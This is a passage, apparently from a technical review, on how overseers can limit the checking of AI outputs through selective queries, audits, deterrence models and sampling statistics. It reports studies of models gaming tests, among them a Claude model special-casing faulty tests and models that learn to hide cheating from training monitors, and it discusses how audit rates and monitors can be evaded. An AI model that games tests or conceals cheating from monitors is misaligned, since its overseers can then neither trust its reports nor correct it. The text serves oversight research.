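| 1 | 63 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 9 | 0 |

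The last row is for majority voting. With one error allowed, the learner follows the majority if fewer than 32 surviving predictors dissent and asks otherwise. Each query removes at least 32 predictors, so the learner makes at most 31 queries before its first error. That error leaves fewer than 32 survivors, and the learner can finish by asking about every disagreement.

Sayedi and colleagues also give a method that suits an overseer well, although they don't discuss oversight. Suppose an unknown set of 100 files is fragile, and a code change is faulty exactly when it touches a fragile file. The learner rejects a change that touches a file it knows to be fragile, and accepts one that touches only files it knows to be safe. Otherwise, it asks the overseer if exactly one touched file has unknown status, and rejects the change if two or more do. Each query reveals the status of one file, and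 each wrong rejection reveals that at least two files are safe. The learner therefore never accepts a faulty change, and if it rejects *M* sound changes, it makes at most 100 − 2*M* queries.

In both results, the learner finds out the right answer after every decision, whether or not it asked. An overseer who accepts or rejects an output without checking it may never learn whether it was faulty. The figures in the table therefore understate the checking needed when errors stay hidden.

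### When no predictor is perfect

If even the best predictor sometimes errs, the system can't drop predictors after one error. It can instead give each predictor a weight, reduce that weight each time the predictor errs, and pick a predictor to follow at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The system's *regret* is the number of errors it makes minus the number the best single predictor makes.

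In *label-efficient prediction*, the system learns the right answer only when it queries. If it queries *k* times on average, at random, over *T* rounds, its expected regret is at most

*T* √(2 ln *K* / *k*),

as Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024) show in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*. The limit grows in proportion to the number of rounds. It depends only weakly on the number of predictors, since going from 1,000 to a million raises it by 41%. Because of the square root, halving the limit takes four times as many queries.

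With 10,000 rounds, 1,000 queries to the overseer and 1,000 predictors, the limit is 1,175 more errors than the best predictor makes. This guarantee is worthless to the company in the running example, which would make only 100 errors if it accepted all 10,000 code changes. Even if the overseer answered in all 10,000 rounds, the standard limit would be 186 more errors than the best predictor makes, which is still above 100.

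A better algorithm wouldn't help much in the worst case. Castro and colleagues cite a proof that any learner's worst-case regret is at least a constant times *T*√(ln(*K* − 1)/*k*). *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) gives an explicit constant of 0.36√α, where α reflects how much the losses vary.

What does help is getting the answer before acting. Russo and colleagues have in mind an online platform that must decide whether to flag each post as harmful and can send only a few posts to human reviewers. If the platform follows the reviewer's decision on those posts, its expected regret is at most *T*<sup>2</sup> ln *K* / *k*<sup>2</sup>. If it also finds out the truth about every other post afterwards, the limit falls to *T* ln *K* / *k*. For 10,000 rounds and 1,000 predictors:

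| Queries | Answer arrives after acting | Answer arrives before acting | Before acting, and the truth about every other output later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,175 | 691 | 69 |
| 2,000 | 831 | 173 | 35 |
| 5,000 | 526 | 28 | 14 |

The improvement arises because the platform is compared with a single predictor. That predictor still makes errors on the posts that humans review, while the platform makes none there, which offsets some of the platform's errors on other posts. If the platform must never exceed *k* queries, instead of making *k* on average, the limits that Russo and colleagues prove for the first two columns are twice as large.

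When queries are random, the chance of asking also doesn't depend on how hard the question is. In the worst case, no way of deciding when to ask is better than tossing a coin. But many situations are easier, and Castro and colleagues designed a rule that takes advantage of this. If the predictors calling an output faulty hold a share *A* of the total weight, the system asks with probability 4*A*(1 − *A*) + η/3, up to a maximum of 1, where η sets how quickly the weights change. With 10,000 rounds and 1,000 predictors, the system asks 2.5% of the time when all the predictors agree, 38% of the time when predictors holding a tenth of the weight disagree with the rest, and always when the weight is evenly split. The limit on regret is still 186, the same as when the overseer answers every round.

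If one predictor is better than every other by at least a fixed margin Δ in each round, the number of queries grows roughly as √*T*/Δ<sup>2</sup>, apart from logarithmic factors. The constants are large, though. For 10,000 rounds and 1,000 predictors, the proved limit is more than 10,000 queries even with the largest possible margin, so it guarantees no saving over querying every round. With 100 million rounds and a margin of 0.5, the limit falls to just under 5% of rounds. Castro and colleagues' simulations were more encouraging, with significantly fewer queries than a system that sees every answer and comparable performance. *Toward a General Theory of Online Selective Sampling* (Hanneke and Yang, 2021) studies the best possible trade-off between queries and errors when the questions come independently from one fixed distribution.

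### When an error cannot be undone

A limit of 28 extra errors is not very useful if any one of them could be fatal. Plaut and colleagues model an agent that can query a mentor. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, so small risks add up. With a payoff of 0.9999 in each of 10,000 rounds, that probability is only 37%. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people observe whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

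Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations, which they call *local generalisation*. If the agent copies what the mentor would do in a situation at distance *d* from the current one, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most λ*d*, for some constant λ.

Local generalisation is not enough by itself. The proof that an agent with a vanishing query rate can do arbitrarily badly uses situations spread evenly along a line. If the line is divided into 10,000 sections, each with one perfectly safe action and one slightly risky one, knowing which is which in one section gives no information about the others. Local generalisation keeps the risk small, at most one in 20,000 per round if λ = 1. But an agent that makes 1,000 queries in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong about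 half the time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is below one in 10,000, while the mentor's is 100%.

The result changes if the agent knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a simple enough class. One measure of simplicity is the *Littlestone dimension*, the number of errors an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is perfect. For a class of 1,000 policies, it is at most nine, the bound given by majority voting. A low VC dimension, which is a weaker requirement, is enough if the situations are not too concentrated in a few places.

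An ordinary learner, which occasionally queries the mentor at random, then proposes an action. This limits the number of errors, meaning times the agent would depart from what the mentor would do. Before acting, the agent checks whether the mentor has taken the proposed action in a situation within a set distance of the current one, and asks for help if not. This limits the harm from each error. The total added risk is at most the number of errors times λ times the distance threshold.

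A smaller threshold makes each error less dangerous but requires more queries to cover the space of situations. If each situation is described by a single feature ranging from 0 to 1, ten points spaced 0.1 apart can cover the range. With ten such features, the same spacing requires ten billion points.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, improve the query bound and extend the method to agents that must also achieve a goal. They start from a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. Some measures of regret would count an agent stuck in Hell as a success, because nothing it could do there would be better. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts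 from the same place and chooses their own actions.

They prove that an agent guaranteed to avoid catastrophe also does nearly as well as the mentor on reward. Over *T* rounds, it loses at most *T* + 1 times the limit on its added risk. The average loss per round therefore goes to zero if the added risk does. The share of rounds with a query also goes to zero, but extremely slowly when situations have many features. Without the constant factors, which could make matters worse:

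| Number of features | Share of rounds with a query, over a million rounds | Rounds before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10<sup>4</sup> |
| 5 | 32% | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| 10 | 53% | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 100 | 93% | 10<sup>202</sup> |

The limit on the added risk falls no faster. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest the bounds could improve significantly if the agent started with existing data, so that it didn't have to cover the whole space by asking.

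Learning without outside help tends to go badly when errors are hard to reverse. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) compared learning methods in simulated environments containing a trap, including some methods designed for safety and others that learn to undo their own actions. As the trap became harder to escape, all of them fell into it more often, while learners that the experimenters returned to the start after each attempt kept learning steadily.

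Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, rely on disagreement, as Taylor does, and use no measure of similarity. Their program imitates a person and keeps a set of plausible models of that person's behaviour. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, and asks the person the rest of the time. Suppose one model gives action A 60% and action B 40%, and another gives each 50%. The program then takes A with probability 50% and B with probability 40%, and asks the person the other 10% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would be unlikely with the person in charge throughout, its probability with the program is also limited. The proof holds for any environment, including one that never resets.

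The paper's toy example is a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, with 531,441 possible models of the agent's choices. Each run had 32,768 time steps, and clients made requests in about three-eighths of them. The program made 487 queries on average, or about 4% of requests, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. The query count is far below the number of models, but the example is idealized because the true model is in the set and never changes.

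### What the guarantees require

All these limits require a restricted set of hypotheses that contains a good one. If 1,000 predictors share a blind spot, perhaps because one company trained them all on the same data, they will agree on a wrong answer and the overseer will never be asked. Random queries would eventually expose the problem but couldn't fix it, since no predictor in the set has the right answer. Cohen and colleagues allow an infinite list of models, such as all programs that run within a certain time, but their program can discard the true model if the designers give that model too little initial weight.

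The limits also depend on the overseer answering reliably. Under the elimination rule, one wrong answer can permanently remove the perfect predictor, and Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the system does nearly as well as the mentor, however good or bad the mentor is. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) relaxes this requirement by having the system learn how to correct experts' answers while it decides which answers to request. Its regret bound accounts for learning the corrections, but it assumes that, for each expert, a single fixed linear rule gives the best correction in every context.

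Finally, errors must be recoverable, or the system must be able to recognise when it needs help. The method in the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) uses statistics to calculate how much labelled data an AI agent built on a language model needs to judge when to escalate a decision. Suppose the agent's warning signal has ten levels, each occurring at least 5% of the time in both of the classes it must tell apart. Under the paper's bound, the agent needs about 13 million labelled observations from each class to keep the excess loss after ten observations below a tenth of the loss at stake, with 95% confidence. The bound may be pessimistic, and one run of an agent can supply thousands of observations, but somebody must already have checked those runs to label them.

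## Audits that change behaviour

In an audit, the overseer checks a selected part of the outputs under a rule fixed in advance, and often penalises the errors it finds. Producers who expect checks and penalties may take more care. The running example leaves out this effect, because the number of faulty code changes doesn't depend on what the overseer checks. Random checks in that example cost more than they saved by catching faults, but they can be worth the money if they also prevent faults.

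### The lowest audit rate that deters

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. Suppose an offender cares only about average winnings and keeps a gain *g* even when caught. With an audit rate *q*, a miss rate *m* and a penalty *F*, the offence stops paying when

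*q*(1 − *m*)*F* > *g*.

Suppose a vendor supplies the company's AI agents and saves $20 on every code change it doesn't test. A $50 check misses skipped tests at the usual rate of 10%. If the contract limits the penalty to $500, the company must audit more than 4.4% of changes to make skipping tests unprofitable. That is about 444 checks a week, at a cost of $22,200. With a $5,000 limit, 45 checks a week would be enough.

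A limit on penalties therefore sets a minimum audit rate. Without a limit, the cheapest policy is to keep raising the penalty and auditing less. Pruzhansky (2004) recounts that early models of tax evasion led to the advice to set an infinite fine and do no audits. In practice, a vendor can't pay more than it owns, and a huge fine would ruin an honest vendor whose work was wrongly judged to be bad.

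How much deterrence saves depends on why the faults occur. If skipped tests caused all 100 weekly faults, the company's total cost would fall to about $22,200, compared with $106,000 for checking the flagged changes. If half were honest errors that testing would have missed, the total would be about $118,000, which is more than checking the flagged changes would cost.

### Which reports to verify

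An overseer can also make fewer checks by focusing on the reports a producer would want to fake. Economists study this as *costly state verification*, a term from a 1979 article by Robert Townsend. In Townsend's model, only the borrower knows how well a project turned out, and the lender must pay to find out. If the lender must either always or never verify a given report, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower repays a fixed sum, and the lender investigates only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay. A borrower who can pay gains nothing by claiming otherwise, because the claim brings an investigation.

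Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that random audits generally do better. Suppose a false claim of poverty saves the borrower $100, and the lender can recover that $100 and take another $100 from anyone it catches. Investigating half the claims is then enough to make lying unprofitable. They also found that the overseer should reward people whose audits show they were honest.

By the same reasoning, an AI agent's report that it failed a task usually needs less checking than a report that it succeeded, unless the agent gains by avoiding work.

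### When the auditor responds too

Becker's condition takes the audit rate as given. But if the threat of an audit stops everyone from cheating, the auditor finds nothing and has a reason to stop looking. An *inspection game* models how each side responds to the other. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies one to two AI models: a *solver* that answers questions and an *auditor* that decides whether to have an answer examined. In that paper, a model having an incentive to do something means only that training makes the behaviour more likely.

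In the simplest version, the solver gains Ω from giving a persuasive but wrong answer. It receives a reward *r*<sub>A</sub> unless an audit exposes the answer, in which case it receives the lower reward *r*<sub>M</sub>. If the auditor examines a share *q* of the answers, cheating changes the solver's average reward by

Ω − *q*(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>).

The solver is indifferent between honesty and cheating when the audit rate *q* equals Ω / (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>). If the gain Ω is 1 and the reward gap *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub> is 10, that rate is 10%.

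The auditor earns *r*<sub>catch</sub> for exposing a wrong answer, loses *r*<sub>fp</sub> for auditing an honest one, and pays *r*<sub>audit</sub> for every audit. If a share *a* of the answers is honest, an audit earns on average

(1 − *a*)*r*<sub>catch</sub> − *a* *r*<sub>fp</sub> − *r*<sub>audit</sub>.

This is zero when *a* = (*r*<sub>catch</sub> − *r*<sub>audit</sub>) / (*r*<sub>catch</sub> + *r*<sub>fp</sub>). The game has a single equilibrium, in which both sides act at random with these probabilities. If an audit costs 1 and auditing an honest answer costs the auditor 1 more, the results are:

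| Solver's reward gap | Auditor's reward for a catch | Audit rate | Honest answers | Wrong answers that escape audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10% | 80% | 18% |
| 20 | 9 | 5% | 80% | 19% |
| 10 | 19 | 10% | 90% | 9% |

Doubling the reward gap halves the audit rate but makes the solver no more honest. If the auditor kept examining 10% of the answers, a solver facing the larger gap would lose 2 on average by cheating and gain only 1, so it would stop. Audits would then find nothing and not be worth doing, so the auditor would cut back. Once the audit rate fell below 5%, the solver would gain from cheating again. The process can balance only where the auditor is indifferent about auditing, and the solver's honesty at that point depends on the auditor's rewards, not the solver's. To make the solver more honest, the overseer has to reward the auditor more for catching it cheating.

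Real learners may never settle at this equilibrium because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, it doesn't generally attract models that adjust gradually. They add that the best outcome for the overseer, full honesty with almost no auditing, isn't an equilibrium as long as cheating brings some gain. They therefore propose changing the rewards during training to hold the two models close to it.

An overseer that can commit to an audit rate avoids the problem. If it checks 11% of answers regardless of what it finds, honesty is the solver's best choice, and doubling the reward gap lowers the required rate to 5.5%. Keeping that commitment is hard after months of audits that catch nothing. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) considers an overseer that can commit to payments but not to inspections, and looks for payments that make occasional inspection believable.

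Agarwal and colleagues suggest a fixed minimum of random review. A trusted judge examines every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of the rest, say 5%. Suppose the judge rejects 90% of the wrong answers it sees and 5% of the right ones, and the auditor flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. With a reward gap of 10, the solver's expected penalty is about 5.5 higher for a wrong answer than for a right one, well above the gain of 1 from cheating. If the auditor stops flagging anything, the difference falls to 0.43 and the solver gains by cheating. The random reviews would deter cheating by themselves only if the reward gap exceeded 23.5.

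### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues tested changing the rewards during training on programming problems. Two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, served as solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined the problem. The auditor then wrote a single test meant to expose a bug, or declined. The problems' own tests determined whether the program was correct. After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round, favouring those that had recently scored well. A correct program scored 1, a bug the auditor caught 0.5, a declined problem 0.1 and a bug the auditor missed −1.

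The main measure was the share of all samples in which the solver submitted an incorrect program, which Agarwal and colleagues call hallucination. On 200 problems kept out of training, with eight attempts at each, the rates were:

| Training method | Incorrect programs |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, fixed rewards for correctness only | 60.8% |
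| Both models, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The reported 52% reduction is from 59.8%, the best rate among the other methods, to 28.6%. The 32% reduction is from 84.0% with fixed rewards for correctness to 56.8% with changing rewards, on 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of programming-contest questions.

Most of the improvement seems to come from declining problems. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to attempt everything, 58% of its programs failed on the first set of problems and 85% on LiveCodeBench, close to the starting model's figures. Most of the problems it had declined were ones it would have failed, since 86% of the forced attempts on them failed in the first set and 99% on LiveCodeBench. An overseer might welcome a model that declines such problems, but on LiveCodeBench it also solved fewer problems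 overall than the model trained with fixed rewards for correctness. Scored by the controller's values, it did worse there than the untrained model. Each method had only one training run.

With the default rewards, the auditor almost stopped writing tests, declining 99.7% of the time at a checkpoint midway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the inspection game, in which the auditor has too little incentive to test once correct programs become common. That explanation is doubtful, because about three in five samples still contained an incorrect program at the end of training. The default rewards also deducted 2 points for an invalid test and nothing for declining to test a faulty program, so an auditor that often wrote invalid tests could score highest by writing none.

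The experiment also doesn't show that a few audits can be as effective as many, because the problems' tests checked every program submitted during training.

### Committing to audit rates

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) assume that the overseer announces how often it will audit each kind of report and commits to those rates. They also assume that if several equilibria are then possible, people settle into the one that is worst for the overseer. The model is meant for programmes such as Supplemental Security Income in the United States, which pays only applicants who claim less than $2,000 in countable assets, and where officials can verify only some of the claims.

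In one example, half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. A false claim to the higher payment costs the applicant 4 if an audit exposes it. If the overseer audits a share *p* of the higher claims, an applicant who qualifies for the lower payment gets 1 by being honest and an expected 2 − 4*p* by lying. Lying stops being profitable at an audit rate of 25%.

The overseer's payoff jumps at an audit rate of 25%. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the payoff per applicant is almost 1.875. At exactly 25%, some applicants are indifferent between lying and honesty, and the pessimistic assumption counts all of them as liars, so the payoff is 0.25. There is no best audit rate, because any rate above 25% can be improved by moving closer to 25%, but the payoff drops at 25% itself. Das and colleagues give a fast method for getting as close to the limiting payoff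 as the overseer wants. An overseer who isn't sure how much applicants gain from lying should leave a wider margin, since auditing slightly too much lowers the payoff far less than auditing slightly too little.

With more kinds of report, the overseer chooses a value *u* for lying and audits report *k* with probability

(pay(*k*) − *u*) / pen(*k*),

where pay(*k*) is the payment for the report and pen(*k*) is the penalty if it proves false. Everyone whose honest payment is above *u* then tells the truth. The overseer never audits claims to payments below *u*, because nobody gains by faking them.

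Stopping every lie may not be worthwhile. Becker asked how many offences society should permit, given the cost of catching and punishing offenders. In simulations by Das and colleagues, the policy that was best for the overseer and the applicants together used fewer audits and allowed more false reports than the policy that was best for the overseer alone.

A fixed budget creates another difficulty. Suppose there are 10,000 applicants in the two-payment example and the overseer has a budget of 1,500 audits. If everyone is honest, 5,000 people claim the higher payment, and auditing just over 1,250 of them is enough to keep them honest. But if all 10,000 claim it, 1,500 audits reach only 15% of them, so each liar expects 1.4 instead of 1 and the lying continues. Das and colleagues prove that no audit rule can guarantee avoiding this outcome unless the budget exceeds 2,500 audits. The overseer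 therefore needs a budget for about twice as many audits as it expects to make.

The budget in the theorem limits the expected number of audits, but Das and colleagues model a population so large that the expected and actual numbers coincide. The difference between the two matters for AI systems because many copies of one model may start cheating at the same time.

When each audit has a price instead, the overseer doesn't need to know how many applicants of each type there are, even if the mix changes every round. It can try out a short list of audit policies and shift towards those that have worked. Over *T* rounds, with *n* applicants and *m* types, its total shortfall compared with the best fixed policy is at most a constant times

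*n*√(*T* *m*<sup>2</sup> log *m*).

Ignoring the constant, the average shortfall with ten types is about 0.15 per applicant per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.015 after a million. The overseer still has to know the payments, the penalties and how much each report is worth to it.

### Adapting to everyone and adapting to each output

Das and colleagues prove that when each audit has a price, an overseer gains essentially nothing by looking at all the reports before setting its audit rates, for example by auditing more when suspiciously many people claim the higher payment. This holds as long as penalties don't grow faster than payments in percentage terms.

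No single applicant can noticeably change the overall distribution of reports, so each responds only to the audit rates that finally apply. Any behaviour that persists under an adaptive rule would therefore also persist if the overseer announced those final rates in advance. The adaptive rule can still help by ruling out worse equilibria, but a fixed rule can do nearly the same if its rates are set slightly above the level at which applicants are indifferent. When the budget is limited, an adaptive rule has an advantage over a fixed one because it can move all the audits to the highest claims when too many people make them.

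This result leaves open whether an overseer should adapt to the risk of each output. Even the fixed policies in the model use different audit rates for different reports, but the model has no further information that separates one report from another of the same kind. A risk signal provides that information, and its value has to be measured because it can't be derived from a theorem about the overall distribution.

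### Using past results

Auditors can also stretch a budget by using past results to decide whom to audit. Greenberg's *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984) divides taxpayers into three groups. The authorities audit a small first group fairly often, a large second group rarely, and everyone in the third group every time. A person in the first group who is caught cheating moves to the second. A person in the second group who is audited moves to the first if found honest, or permanently to the third if caught cheating.

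The scheme audits repeat offenders much more heavily, but a first offence lowers the chance of an audit. After that offence, the penalty for the next one is higher, because being caught again means constant audits for ever. If people care enough about the future, this threat keeps the second group honest, so nobody enters the third.

Suppose 10,000 taxpayers are split into two groups, with audit rates of 50% in the first and 1% in the second. If everyone in the first group cheats, equal numbers move in each direction between the groups when the first has 196 members and the second has 9,804. About 2% of taxpayers then cheat, and the authorities make about 196 audits a round. Lowering the 1% rate reduces both figures, so Greenberg could show that any budget can bring evasion as close to zero as desired. But the lower the rate, the more patient people must be for the threat to work.

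The scheme suits the companies that supply AI agents better than it suits the agents themselves, because a company has a reputation and future income to protect. An agent may exist for only one task, and its developer may replace the underlying model within months.

### Checking a few claims

Auditing part of each report would also save effort. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), the language model GPT-4.1 played both a trader who proposed financial trades and a risk manager who approved them. The trader backed each proposal with four claims that a program could verify, for example, that the risk was within the limit. The risk manager audited each proposal with a set probability, checking one to four of its claims.

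When the risk manager audited 30% of the proposals, 0.6% of the trades it accepted broke the limits if it checked one claim, and 1.0% if it checked all four. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the prospect of a random spot-check makes the proposer more careful with the whole report.

Their own condition for deterrence casts doubt on this. A trader who gains *V* from an approval and loses *L* if caught, ignoring the cost of writing the report, should be honest only if the chance of detection is at least *V* / (*V* + *L*). Since only 30% of proposals faced an audit, that chance could never exceed 30%:

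| Gain from approval | Loss if caught | Detection needed | Bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |

Bad approvals stayed rare even where cheating should have been worthwhile. They were also below 1% without audits, so the model may have had little tendency to cheat. No one-claim audits failed, but 26% of four-claim audits did, perhaps because some faults appear only when the checker compares two claims. The experiment gives better evidence that checkable claims help honest traders. The risk manager approved more than 96% of borderline but acceptable trades when traders could make such claims, and at most about 9% when they couldn't.

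### Whether penalties work on AI systems

The offender in Becker's model has something to lose and thinks ahead. An AI system has no money to lose, so a penalty can affect it only by changing the model during training or by changing what it does when it expects an audit.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du et al., 2026) tested the first route on small open-weight models. Training rewarded each answer with a score from an unreliable grading model. An audit replaced that score with one from more reliable graders and deducted a fine if the first score had been much too generous. The experiments varied the audit rate but kept the expected fine (the audit rate times the severity) constant. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% increased how often separate judge models preferred the trained model's answers by about 4 percentage points, while rare audits with severe fines did barely better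 than no audits. Becker's model predicts equal deterrence in both cases.

Becker had noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of punishment matters more than its severity. The comparison is not a clean test of this, because each audit also gave the model a more accurate score, so auditing ten times as often improved the training signal even apart from the fines. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer can't replace frequent audits in training with a few very large penalties.

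Penalties in training can also teach a model to hide its cheating. Wang and colleagues also tried auditing an answer only when the unreliable grading model scored it higher than a second such model did by more than a fixed margin. They saw an early sign of answers clustering just below that margin. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models the problem more generally. In its example, the monitor used in training detects 90% of open cheating but only 10% of concealed cheating, and concealment reduces the model's reward by 0.02. If each penalty subtracts one unit of reward, concealed cheating earns more than open cheating once detected cheating is penalised more than 2.5% of the time (0.02 / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.025). Before penalties, honest work earns 0.02 less than concealed cheating on tasks the model can solve, so honest work earns the most on those tasks once that rate passes 20%. On tasks it can't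 solve, honest work earns nothing, and concealed cheating earns more even if detected cheating is always penalised. A large enough reward for correctly reporting that a task is impossible removes that advantage.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tested the second route with programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, because one of the tests expected a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 such tasks by writing code that handled the faulty test as a special case. Adding one sentence to its instructions changed this:

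| Added sentence | Tasks with cheating, of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case the tests | 1 |

The notices didn't reduce the model's success on the ordinary versions of the tasks. None of the sentences mentioned a penalty, and a plain instruction worked better than any warning of review, so Sonnet may have been responding to hints about what its users wanted rather than weighing the chance of being caught. Two other Claude models cheated far less without any notice. Opus 5.5 cheated in 2.8% of the impossible tasks and Haiku 5.5 in 1.7%, compared with 21.7% for Sonnet over a larger set.

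Models may also fail to work out what an audit rule implies. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models choose between truthful and misleading reports. When the expected payoff was shown next to each option, they nearly always picked the one that paid best, truthful or not. When they had only a description of the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often, even under a rule that favoured it. A badly framed penalty can also backfire. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a study of daycare centres where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because they treated it as the price of being late.

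Penalties may not deter some models. Penalising a deployed model changes its behaviour only if the model anticipates the penalty or its developers train it further. One success may also be worth so much to a model that no available penalty outweighs it. If getting a planted vulnerability accepted is worth 50 times the largest penalty, deterrence requires a 98% chance of detection, by the formula that Bańka and Chudziak use. With a 10% miss rate, checking every output gives only a 90% chance. Audits can then protect the company only by catching the faulty change itself, which a random 5% audit with the same miss rate does 4.5% of the time.

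## What a limited sample can establish

A random check is unlikely to catch any particular fault, but it helps to show how common faults are. Estimating this takes more checks when faults are rarer. Unless a miss rate is given, the calculations below assume that a check never misses a fault, so they show the best an overseer could do.

### When the checks find nothing

If a share *p* of all outputs is faulty, the chance that *n* random checks find nothing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

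*p* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

An overseer who makes *n* checks and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than that, a sample with no errors would turn up less than one time in twenty. Establishing a rate below 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors, and establishing one below 0.01% takes about 30,000. If the sample contains one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

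Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some surgeons claimed their operations had no complications. A surgeon with 60 trouble-free operations can rule out only complication rates above about 5%.

The company in the running example could use the rule to test its risk signal. A check pays for itself when the chance of a fault is at least 2.8%, so the company might want evidence that the fault rate among the 9,000 unflagged changes is lower than that before leaving them unchecked. Checking 107 of them and finding no faults would provide that evidence, at a cost of $5,350. Since the true rate is 0.22%, the company has a 79% chance of getting that result.

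Much lower rates are harder to establish. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The largest set it reviews has 2,100 prompts, so even a test with no harmful answers can't rule out a harm rate of 0.14%. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of giving none in a 313-prompt test.

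*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that testers would need about three billion clean runs to show that a program fails less than once in a billion runs. Mathematical proof can reduce this number. If testers can prove the program safe on all but a thousandth of its inputs, weighted by how often they occur, they need to sample only the rest, and three million clean runs are enough.

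*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) also uses multilevel splitting, which divides a rare event into stages. Suppose an AI agent must complete three stages to carry out a cyberattack, and testers can start it at any of them. About 410 clean runs per stage would show that the agent completes each stage less than 1% of the time, so the whole attack would succeed less than once in a million attempts, with 95% confidence overall. Showing the same by testing complete attacks would take three million clean runs. The method works only if every attack has to go through those stages and the testers start the agent in situations that a real attack would produce.

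All these figures treat the trials as independent. Suppose again that a common cause spoils every unflagged change in one week out of 450. If the company checks 1,000 changes in a good week, it still has only one observation for estimating how often bad weeks occur. Even 100 clean weeks would show only that fewer than about 3% of weeks are bad.

### The chance of catching at least one fault

If the overseer checks a random tenth of a large batch, each fault has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample. The probability that the sample contains at least one of *k* faults is therefore about 1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>.

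| Faults in the batch | Chance that a 10% sample contains at least one | Share to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 2 | 19% | 78% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 30 | 96% | 9.5% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 3% |

Catching one fault is most useful when it helps the company find or prevent others. Suppose an AI agent keeps making the same mistake, and the company can correct it once someone notices. If the company checks 10% of the agent's changes, it will let through nine faulty ones on average before it catches one. At $2,000 each, those nine cost $18,000, whether they arrive in a day or over a year.

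A random sample can easily miss a fault that occurs only once, even a disastrous one. Suppose one of the 10,000 changes would cost the company $20 million. Checking a random 1,000 of them costs $50,000 and reduces the expected loss by $2 million, so it is well worth doing, but there is still a 90% chance that the company accepts the disastrous change. For a 95% chance of catching it, the company would have to check 9,500 changes. Apart from any deterrent effect, random sampling therefore works well against frequent small errors but poorly against a planted vulnerability.

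### Longer outputs, weaker evidence

The same arithmetic is behind the result by Bańka and Chudziak that five random checks miss both false claims in a bad report 22% of the time if it has 10 claims and 88% of the time if it has 80. They also ask how far a reader should trust a report that passes. If a share *g* of all reports is good and a bad report passes with probability *s*, the chance that a passing report is good is

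*g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*)*s*).

They call this the *predictive value of a pass*. If half of all reports are good and the rest contain two false claims each:

| Claims in the report | Reports that pass five checks | Passing reports that are good | Checks needed for 80% of passing reports to be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 82% | 5 |
| 20 | 78% | 64% | 10 |
| 40 | 88% | 57% | 20 |
| 80 | 94% | 53% | 40 |

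If five claims are checked in each report, longer reports are more likely to pass, and passing is weaker evidence that a report is good. With 80 claims, passing raises the chance that a report is good from 50% to only 53%. If publishing a bad report does four times as much harm as publishing a good one does good, the publisher should require at least an 80% chance that the report is good. Passing five checks is enough to reach 80% for a report with 10 claims, but not for one with 20.

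The dilution is worst when errors are few. When Bańka and Chudziak made a fifth of the claims false in every bad report, regardless of its length, the predictive value fell only from 82% to 76% as reports grew from 10 to 80 claims.

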